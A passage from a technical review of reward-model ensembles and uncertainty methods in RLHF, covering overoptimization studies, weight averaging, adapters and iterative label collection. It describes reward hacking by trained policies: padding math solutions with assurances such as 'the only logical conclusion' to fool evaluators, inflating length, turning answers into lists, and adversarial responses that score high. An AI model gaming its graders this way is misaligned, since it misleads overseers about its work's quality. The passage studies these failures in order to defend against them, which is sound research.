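The win rates follow the same order. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the T5 judge preferred the result to the starting policy's summary on 85.3% of posts. With the mean rule, a fine-tune ensemble raised this to 87.3% and a pretrain ensemble to 90.0%. On the assistant task, with the best of 32 answers, the win rates were 77.9% for the single model, 80.5% for the fine-tune ensemble and 81.6% for the pretrain ensemble. A larger reward model helped about as much as an ensemble. Five pretrained 770-million-parameter models together reached 85.0% on Reddit summaries, close to the 85.3% of one 3-billion-parameter model. When PaLM 2 was the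 judge, ensembles were significantly better than single models on both tasks, but pretrain ensembles were significantly better than fine-tune ensembles only on Reddit summaries.

Under PPO, the benefit depended heavily on the size of the reward models. The table shows the T5 judge's average reward on the assistant task, where the ensembles use the mean rule.

| Reward model size | KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
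|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 770 million | 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 770 million | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

At the smallest size, halving the KL penalty lowered the judged quality in all three cases, but by less with the pretrain ensemble (0.53 points) than with the single model (1.38 points). At 770 million parameters, overoptimization occurred only with the single model. At 3 billion, it occurred only when the penalty fell to 0.01, where the single model's score fell to 2.25 while the ensembles' scores still improved.

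On Reddit summaries, the smallest reward models failed with or without an ensemble. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the judged reward was about −0.4 for single models and both kinds of ensemble. With a penalty of 0.01, it was −1.78 for single models, −1.31 for the fine-tune ensemble and −0.82 for the pretrain ensemble. Making the ensembles pessimistic by subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, giving −1.19 for the fine-tune ensemble and −0.96 for the pretrain ensemble.

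Even these figures may be too favorable, because the T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members and probably shared some of their errors. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimization under PPO than the T5 judge's rewards did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### The errors that remained

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared what policies had learned to write with the preference data. They trained some policies against the mean reward from a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models, and others against each member alone.

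On the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and lost most of their specifics, and the share containing numbers dropped rapidly.

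The causes of these errors differ. In the Reddit data, labelers slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and PPO amplified these preferences into strong tendencies. The comparisons showed no such preference for lists, so that tendency must have another source, perhaps pretraining or some other feature that lists tend to have. The missing numbers suggest a problem with the task itself, because a summary that leaves out a figure cannot get it wrong. Even a perfect model of factual support would therefore reward the omission. All the reward models favored this strategy, which Eisenstein and colleagues suggest is why ensembles brought only small gains on the news task.

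The policy trained against the ensemble's mean reward produced about the same share of lists as policies trained against three of its five members, while policies trained against the other two apparently did not. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report whether a pessimistic rule would have kept lists down, although it might have in this case. It would have done less to limit length, which grew substantially under every member.

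### Why the members extrapolate alike

Five reward models disagree more and more as the policy moves away from their training data, but the reward can grow much faster than their disagreement.

In an invented example, the summaries in the preference data are at most 40 words long, and labelers slightly prefer longer ones within that range. An ensemble of five reward models learns this preference from the same comparisons. Each member adds about 0.10 points per word, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across members. Suppose that every member extends this trend in a straight line beyond 40 words, where there are no comparisons to correct it.

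At 140 words, the members have added 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Disagreement has grown, but the reward has grown ten times as much. The mean minus the standard deviation keeps rising by 0.09 points per word at any length. A variance penalty does eventually stop the growth, because it increases with the square of the distance. With λ = 0.5, however, the combined score is

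0.10·L − 0.5·(0.01·L)²

where L is the number of words beyond 40, and this peaks at L = 1,000. Long before that, people would have stopped liking the summaries.

The result is very different if the comparisons don't determine the direction of the slope. If some members add 0.10 points per word and others subtract as much, the average slope is near zero, and any pessimistic rule penalizes changes in length. Ensembles therefore work well on features for which the data give no evidence and the members' predictions differ, but badly when the data contain a consistent trend that holds only over a limited range. Shared pretraining can also make ensembles less effective by pushing all members' predictions in the same direction.

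Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation, citing earlier research which found that disagreement among the members of a neural network ensemble reflects uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but understates it far from the training data. For a reward model, the boundary lies where two responses are about equally good. Optimization moves the policy away from this boundary, toward responses that every member scores far above the alternatives.

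Reward models are much less accurate on responses that the preference data does not support. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the responses a policy generated during training by whether each token was a plausible continuation, judging by the responses in the preference data. They then paired these responses with the starting policy's answers. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the response had this support, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% when it did not, which is not far above chance. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Because all members of an ensemble may overestimate these responses together, Dai and colleagues penalize the unsupported tokens directly, whether or not the reward models disagree about them.

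### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both groups found that ensembles beat single reward models in most of their comparisons, but they reported different amounts of remaining overoptimization. Several features of the experiments help explain the difference.

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In the simulation, the gold model defines quality, so its labels contain no systematic error, and the errors that Coste and colleagues added were random. Random errors weaken a trend without reversing it. If the gold model prefers the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time, then after a quarter of the labels are flipped, the more accurate answer is still labeled better 65% of the time. Human labelers who rely on a shortcut, such as length, repeat the same error, and every member of the ensemble learns it.

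The two groups also used different criteria. Coste and colleagues considered overoptimization eliminated when the gold reward no longer fell, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked directly for habits such as turning answers into lists. A policy can meet the first criterion even if half its answers turn into lists, as long as the gold model does not score lists lower.

Eisenstein and colleagues also optimized more thoroughly. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, and varied the distance from the starting model by changing the KL penalty between runs. Coste and colleagues plotted intermediate points from shorter runs. Eisenstein and colleagues object that an intermediate policy may not have reached the highest reward available at its distance, so it may have exploited the reward models less than it could have. The 10,000-step runs partly address this objection,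 but only for one reward model size and with noisy labels.

The combining rule explains less of the disagreement. In the PPO runs on human comparisons, subtracting the standard deviation was no better overall than taking the mean, although Eisenstein and colleagues did use the mean when they looked for lists and long summaries, and Coste and colleagues had seen the mean fail on noisy labels. A lack of diversity among the members cannot explain the disagreement, because the pretrain ensembles were more diverse than any that Coste and colleagues used and still left these errors in place.

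The conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues is safer to rely on for a developer who trains on human comparisons. The simulation shows how well ensembles can work when the labels have no consistent bias.

### How much averaging can remove

According to the convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, averaging removes the members' independent errors but keeps any bias they share, which explains both results.

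The analysis by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also shows why a modest shared error can have a large effect on the policy. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. An error of ε in that reward therefore multiplies the response's odds, relative to a correctly scored response, by e^(ε/β). For ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of 148. If five ensemble members have independent errors of typical size 0.5, their average is off by about 0.22 and the factor falls to about 9. If all members make the same error of 0.5, the factor stays at 148 however many members the ensemble has, and halving β to 0.05 raises it to about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments of their own and treat the findings of the 2023 studies as established.

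Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no statistic computed from the ensemble members' scores can reveal how much error the members share, because lowering a response's true quality and raising every member's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Measuring shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels.

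Disagreement can even be misleading when one compares ensembles. If the members' errors have variance s² and correlation ρ, the expected variance of the scores around their mean is

s² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k

for k members with a common zero point. Take five members with s² = 1. If their errors are independent, the expected disagreement is 0.80 and the error variance of their average is 0.20. With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement is only 0.08, but the error variance is 0.92. The ensemble whose members agree more is much less accurate.

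Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much best-of-n can exploit the remaining error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response is overrated by at most √(2v·log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the average score. For n = 12,500 and s² = 1, the limit is 4.3 points for a single reward model and 1.9 for five independent ones. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 3.4 for five members, and adding more cannot bring it below 3.1.

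The paper tested how correlated real reward models are on a panel of four: two DeBERTa models, one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. On responses from two small language models, the panel's average was only as accurate as that of about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.55. The true correlation may be lower, because each judge's errors were measured against another learned judge, and the paper shows that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

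Increasing the panel from one judge to four reduced overrating much more than it improved the choice of response. The amount by which the selected response was overrated fell by a third for one language model and by almost half for the other. Its shortfall in quality, compared with the best of the 32 candidates, fell by only 10% and 16%.

Ensembles still made many errors in a test on school mathematics problems with known answers. A very weak language model wrote 32 candidate solutions for each problem, and 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct candidate. The mean of five judges picked a correct solution for 12 problems. A single judge, chosen for its performance on separate problems, picked one for 9, and the pessimistic rules picked one for 13. These counts are too small to show which combining rule is best.

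### Tests on newer and larger models

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average confidence of four language models from different families that its answer was correct. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the average score kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator. The policy had learned to pad its solutions for the single evaluator with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and with four evaluators it went back to similar assurances, which most of them accepted.

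Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the training problems helped more than adding three evaluators. It largely eliminated the collapse, even with a single evaluator. The evaluators were general language models answering a question, and none had been trained on comparisons. One of the four was the policy itself, which may have made the group easier to exploit.

For reward models of a more realistic size, the best evidence is about what disagreement can detect. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed, and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly have added noise. They then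 trained a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scored high and the other scored low, and on those responses the correlation was −0.70.

This supports using disagreement to flag extreme responses, but the test could not reveal shared errors. The adversarial policy searched for responses that the second reward model scored low, so the search did not target responses that both models overrated.

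The same attack worked on much larger reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, in more than 80% of attempts. It found high-scoring responses with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle. Errors specific to one reward model therefore persist at that size, and a second, separately developed reward model can expose them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such responses to the training comparisons, each as the losing response, and retrained the reward model. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

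Most tests that train a policy against an ensemble have been small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes five-member ensembles among its baselines, but its policy has only 0.5 billion parameters. Afrin and Shihab list frontier-size language models among the cases that remain untested. It is therefore still unknown whether larger reward models share more or fewer of their errors, and the computing resources required are probably one reason. According to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten separate reward models of just 2 billion parameters each would take about 90 gigabytes of storage.

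## Getting the benefit of an ensemble for less compute

A full ensemble of k reward models requires k training runs, enough memory to hold k models while the policy trains, and k scoring passes on every response. In 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, lists 8 GB for a model with 4 billion parameters and 24 GB for one with 12 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 14 GB, so five take about 70 GB, most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU. The policy and the starting model also need memory. The extra scoring passes add relatively little time, because a reward model processes a finished response in a single pass, while the policy generates it token by token.

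Most of the designs that use less compute do so by sharing weights between ensemble members, but members with more in common may also make more of the same errors.

### Several heads on one backbone

The ensemble that needs the least compute puts several scoring heads on one language model, called the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and each head turns those features into a score. With 4,096 features, a linear head has about 4,096 weights and takes up 8 KB. Five heads on a 7-billion-parameter backbone therefore take up 14 GB in total and need one training run and one scoring pass.

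*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained three linear heads together with a shared 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. It compared this multi-head model with a single reward model and with a full ensemble of three. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under long PPO training with the single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. The multi-head model largely avoided the fall and reached about the same gold reward as the full ensemble. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, while each member of the full ensemble was trained for three passes.

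"About the same" is based on reading curves averaged over three seeds, since Ahmed and colleagues give no win rates. They stopped at three members because, they say, earlier work found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues found four members noticeably better than three, so a larger full ensemble might have beaten the three heads.

An ensemble whose heads share a backbone loses much of its diversity. If head i computes its score as wᵢ·z, where z is the list of features, each head gives the same score to two responses with the same features. If the backbone's features don't distinguish a correct date from a wrong one, no head can penalize the wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble with a shared backbone was better calibrated than a single model, but its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Ahmed and colleagues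 suspect their own results were better because instructions are more varied than the summaries in that study, but they did not test this.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ inside the backbone as well. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Each member of the ensemble has its own A and B for each adapted matrix, and all members share W₀.

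*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained five adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The adapters amounted to 1.25% of the model's parameters, or less than 0.2 GB, so the ensemble fits in a little over 14 GB. Training also takes less memory, because the optimizer keeps gradients and running averages only for the adapter weights. Scoring still takes five passes through the model, since each adapter changes the calculation from the early layers onward.

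Ordinary adapters were too similar to one another. B starts at zero, so all members start with the same backbone, and training moves them only a short distance from it. In a summarization experiment, the members' disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of optimization, but then barely distinguished good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100 nats.

Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. To compute it, they stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and divide its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If each of five A matrices has 16 perpendicular rows of equal length, the ratio is √16 = 4 when the matrices are identical and √80, or about 8.9, when all 80 rows are perpendicular to each other. Raising the ratio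 pushes the members to respond to different directions in their input. With this term, the members' disagreement rose gradually throughout optimization, making it a more useful warning.

On human comparisons of assistant answers, a single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 reward model was 68.5% accurate, the ordinary adapter ensemble 71.0% and the diverse one 72.0%. The baselines didn't include a single adapter, so part of the gain may come from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning. With a 330-million-parameter model on summaries, the three results were within 0.3 points of each other.

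Policies trained on the mean score of the diverse ensemble still overoptimized. When Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation, the gold reward no longer fell in the summarization experiment. The penalized policy had a lower proxy reward but a higher gold reward, which is consistent with the penalty removing false gains. The method also beat ordinary RLHF on the assistant task, but the gold model for that task had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the reward models. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too large for good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

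### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train M separate reward models and average their weights to form one model. The merged model is no larger than a single member, so it needs 14 GB and one scoring pass regardless of M. Training still takes M runs. They also averaged several checkpoints from a single run, which took less compute but gave lower accuracy.

It is surprising that this works at all. If two networks are trained from scratch, a feature that one computes in its 12th hidden unit may be in the 300th unit of the other, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model have their units in the same places and differ only slightly. Let φ̄ be the average of the members' weights, and write member i's weights as φ̄ + δᵢ, so that the δᵢ sum to zero. If they are small, then

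r(φ̄ + δᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄)·δᵢ

Averaging this over the members cancels the last term, so the merged model's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on summaries written by models not represented in the training data. Merged pairs of reward models were about as accurate as two-member ensembles, and at least as accurate as their members were on average.

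The method therefore can't use pretrain ensembles, which did best in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, so its members have to get their diversity from smaller differences. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the members from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run.

Weight averaging also suppresses features that only a few members have learned. In a simplified two-layer model where a share p of training runs learn a certain feature, averaging many members' scores gives that feature a weight of p. The merged model gives it p², because weight averaging shrinks both the feature and the next layer's weight on it. A feature that one run in five learns therefore gets 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model. This should help with label noise, which different runs memorize in different ways. When Ramé and colleagues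 flipped 25% of the training labels, the merged model fitted the flipped labels less closely than the ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new models. But weight averaging doesn't weaken a preference for length that every run learns, because p = 1.

In the reported best-of-n results, the judge preferred the merged model's choice to a random sample from the same policy up to 92.5% of the time. In the reported reinforcement learning results, a policy trained against a merge of six reward models beat the policy it started from on 99.8% of prompts. A policy trained with a merged model beat one trained with a single reward model on 79.4% of prompts.

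The judge was a large version of Google's PaLM that had also labeled the training data. Any bias in its labels counted as quality, so the win rates may be higher than human judges would give. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also limited, because Ramé and colleagues had the resources to run ensembles of only two members. With two members each, the merged model still led to better policies than the ensemble, as scored by a larger, separately pretrained reward model. Merging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but did not raise the peak score, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

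A merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize or to use for choosing what to label. A developer who keeps the separate members can still run them occasionally on a sample of the policy's responses to check whether their scores have begun to diverge.

Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM to train its released Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training combined weight-averaged reward models, which learned from human feedback, with rewards from running code and checking answers to math problems. Gemma 3 shows that the method is practical for released models, but the description of its training gives neither the number of reward models averaged nor a measure of how much the averaging helped.

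### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

The experiments above each tested one design, on different data and with different base models. *RewardUQ* compares four designs under the same conditions.

| Method | Where the spread of scores comes from | What is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small two-layer networks on the same features | Heads only |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own head | Adapters and heads |
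| DPO with dropout | 20 random masks that switch off some final-layer features | Whole language model |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for the uncertainty in one head's weights | Head only |

The DPO method uses β log(π/π₀) as the score and recalculates it under each mask. The Bayesian head needs no ensemble. It computes the uncertainty of a response with features z as

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

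The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the two responses differ by 1 in a single feature and are otherwise identical. The uncertainty per unit of that feature is then 1/√(100 + λ), or about 0.1. For a feature in which the responses never differ, it is 1/√λ, which is 10 if λ = 0.01. A new comparison adds one term to the sum, so updating the estimate takes little compute.

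*RewardUQ* measures accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It then separates confident predictions, where the two responses' intervals don't overlap, from the rest. For the head ensemble and the dropout method, an interval extends two standard deviations on each side of the mean. If a is the accuracy, CT the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

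CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of comparisons, and is confident on 60% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. Then CT is 0.48, CF is 0.04, and the score is 0.46. The score falls to 0.40 if the model is confident about everything, and to zero if it is never confident.

Two separate measures assess calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions by their predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the prediction came true. If responses with a predicted 80% chance of being preferred win only 70% of the time, that group's gap is 0.10. The second measure applies the same idea to the lower and upper bounds of the predicted probability range but counts only violations, such as a lower bound of 60% on pairs where the response wins 50% of the time. The ranking score is also needed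 because very wide ranges would do well on this second measure but be useless.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. They started from either general Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or Qwen 3 reward models (0.6 to 8 billion) that another group had trained on about 26 million comparisons. They used the adapter and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because those methods needed more compute.

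No method was best in every setting, and model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head, which leave the backbone fixed, did much better when they started from an existing reward model than when they started from a general model. In the latter case, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can adjust the features. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, though the head ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

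Calibration differed less. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 for its predictions and below 0.01 for its bounds. One exception among the larger models was the head ensemble on the general 32-billion-parameter model, whose bound error rose sharply. (The calibration errors of about 0.5 that Zhai and colleagues report are not comparable. By the usual definition, a model that was always fully confident but right only 70% of the time would have an error of 0.30.)

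Much of the benefit of starting from a reward model may simply come from more preference data, since those starting models were trained on 26 million comparisons, far more than any of the three training datasets contains.

More importantly, *RewardUQ* trained no policies. RewardBench responses have not been optimized against the reward models being tested. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, disagreement was a useful signal on adversarial responses but not on ordinary ones, so a ranking on ordinary responses may not carry over to policy training.

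### One model with a calibrated interval

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model that predicts a range of likely rewards. The model outputs several quantiles, each a value that a given share of rewards should fall below. To learn the 90% quantile, training penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty is one that 90% of rewards fall below. The median serves as the score.

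The predicted ranges may be too narrow, so Pan and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, a method for turning predictions into intervals with a guaranteed rate of coverage. Suppose the model outputs 11 quantiles, which mark off ten segments, each with a 10% chance of containing the reward. The procedure is:

1. Set aside some rated responses that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, count how many neighboring segments an interval needs in order to include the actual rating, always using the shortest run of segments of that length.
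3. Sort the counts. With 999 responses and a target of 90%, take the 900th smallest.
4. Give every new response the shortest interval with that many segments.

If a new response comes from the same distribution as the 999, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The interval therefore has at least a 90% chance of including the new response's rating, even if the reward model is poor, although a poor model's intervals are wider.

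The width of the interval then affects policy training. Pan and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. In their example, a group of four responses has a mean reward of 9. A wordy response mistakenly gets a reward of 20, which gives it an advantage of 1.66, while a useful one gets 8, which gives it an advantage of −0.15.

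To correct this, they convert each interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate s of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

(s / (s + nᵢ)) · (rᵢ − mean) / √s

Suppose the noise variance is 81 for the wordy response and 1 for each of the others. The correction weakens the push toward the wordy response, whose advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.51. But it still penalizes the useful response, whose advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.20, because the formula still uses the ordinary mean, which the mistaken reward has inflated.

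For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the most certain predictions and measured how close those predictions were to the responses' ratings. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, the mean squared error was 0.383 for their method, 0.473 for an ordinary ensemble and 1.481 for a randomly chosen half. Their method also had the lowest error on the other two datasets. They write in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for the reward model and leave wider tests of policy training to future work.

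The guarantee also stops applying once the policy produces responses unlike the rated ones, which is when overoptimization occurs. The method needs numerical ratings because a comparison doesn't provide a reward value for the interval to contain. The width of an interval partly reflects disagreement among raters, which more data would not remove.

### Which method for which use

The table gives approximate costs for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, with five members where the method has members.

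| Method | Training | Memory for scoring | Passes per response | Uncertainty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 5 full runs | 70 GB | 5 | Disagreement |
| Heads on one backbone | 1 run | 14 GB | 1 | Disagreement over the same features |
| LoRA adapters | 5 light runs | 14.2 GB | 5 | Disagreement |
| Weight averaging | 5 full runs | 14 GB | 1 | None |
| Quantile model | 1 run plus calibration | 14 GB | 1 | Interval width |

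A developer who only wants a steadier score should probably average the reward models' weights. Losing the disagreement signal may matter little, because pessimistic scoring was no better overall than the mean when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on human comparisons. Weight averaging is also the only one of these compute-saving methods reported to have been used in a released model family.

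Diverse adapters have the most direct evidence for use as a penalty during policy training, including a test with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Taking the minimum score across several heads requires less compute and worked at 1.3 billion parameters, but the heads can't account for anything missing from their shared features.

Speed matters more when choosing which responses to label, because the developer may want to score many candidates for each one that a person sees. A head ensemble or a Bayesian head on an existing reward model can score 1,000 candidates with 1,000 passes through the backbone, whereas five adapters would need 5,000. Poor uncertainty estimates also do less harm here than in a penalty, since a badly chosen comparison only wastes a label. Quantile intervals are less suitable, because the widest ones may be for responses that people simply disagree about.

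## Collecting comparisons in rounds

An ensemble makes better use of the comparisons a developer already has. If every member shares an error, the developer needs new comparisons to correct it, preferably of responses that the policy writes now. Developers usually collect these in rounds, each of which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the current policy, or from several recent versions of it.
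2. Have people choose the better response.
3. Set aside some of the new comparisons for testing, add the rest to the preference data, and retrain the reward model.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, which stays fixed during this step.
5. Compare the new policy with the previous one, using people or a judge that played no part in training.
6. If the new policy is better, use it to write the responses for the next round.

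*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives the core of this loop in symbols. In round t, the developer trains reward model rₜ on preference data Dₜ, trains policy πₜ against rₜ, and has people compare pairs of πₜ's responses. Adding those comparisons to Dₜ gives Dₜ₊₁. When rₜ scores responses from πₜ, its newest training data therefore comes from πₜ₋₁, the previous round's policy.

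Retraining the reward model during step 4 would narrow this gap. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual reason for keeping it fixed is to stop the policy's objective from changing during training.

### Retraining while the policy trains

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues kept training their policy while people labeled its latest responses, instead of collecting comparisons in separate rounds. Labelers chose the best of four responses so that, after reading a long post, they could judge more than two summaries of it.

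A formula set how many labels had to be in hand before the policy could write its nth training response:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/E)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N is the final total, and E is the number of responses in the whole run, which was 2 million. Training paused if the labelers fell behind. With 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, training needs 10,000 + 0.75 × 50,000 = 47,500 labels by the halfway point. The first quarter of training uses about 21,900 new labels and the last quarter about 3,100. Collecting more labels early makes sense because an early label helps train every later reward model, while one that arrives near the end can hardly affect the policy.

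Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. If the intervals in this example are 2,500 labels, the first retraining comes after 2.5% of the run, the 15th at the halfway point and the last after 78%. The reward model then stays fixed for the policy's last 450,000 or so responses. Since a new reward model can have a different zero point and scale, they normalized each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. Without this step, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward could change with each retraining.

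Online collection seemed to help with summaries. When both policies were trained on 60,000 labels, people preferred the online policy's summary to the offline policy's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the two policies were about equally good. Each summary result came from a single pair of training runs, so these results are less certain than they look. In the same evaluations, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, which suggests that luck in a training run can matter as much as how the labels were collected.

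Despite the apparent gain, the group decided not to use continuous collection in future work. Labeling, reward modeling and policy training ran as one distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. The researchers could often find the bug only by temporarily going back to offline training.

Label quality was a bigger problem. The labels had to come back quickly, which left little time to check them. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices had already gone into the reward model. The researchers often noticed a decline in quality only after a run had finished. The company mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used responses from the starting model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. When the researchers checked a sample afterward, two labelers agreed on the best of four summaries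 46% of the time, compared with 61% for two of the researchers and 25% for random choices.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. The developer can then check each batch before using it and work on the reward model separately. They cited an earlier dialogue study in which batched and continuous training performed about equally well in simulation.

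### How long should a round be?

Shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy, but each additional round helps less. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that the gain from splitting training into k stages grows with log k, so going from eight stages to sixteen adds as much as going from one to two, but takes eight more reward models instead of one.

Each round also has fixed costs. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a fairly small contract to buy comparisons from a data company might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks, which comes to about $83,000 per batch. Buyers often discard a larger share of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

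The timing is hard to change once the contract is signed, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. If a developer's new policy is late, the developer may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from an old or unsatisfactory policy. If the training code isn't ready when the data arrive, the comparisons become outdated. Lambert expects that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contribute to a final model.

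Computing time was a smaller obstacle in at least one large project. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that one PPO iteration on its 70-billion-parameter chat model took about 330 seconds and that each run took 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours. That is well under a week, although the developer also needs time to train the reward model and evaluate the result.

Evaluation puts a practical lower limit on the length of a round. To distinguish a win rate of 52% from 50% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 2,400 human judgments. For a win rate of 51%, it needs about 9,600. If halving the length of a round also halves its gain, each evaluation needs four times as many judgments, and there are twice as many evaluations. Some of these judgments can also be used to train the reward model. Meta had labelers compare responses from its new and previous models at the start of the next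 round, and used their choices both to evaluate the new model and as training data for the reward model.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic switched to collecting comparisons in rounds of about a week because their reward models were unreliable at high scores. When they tested a reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, and the preference data contained few pairs of good responses.

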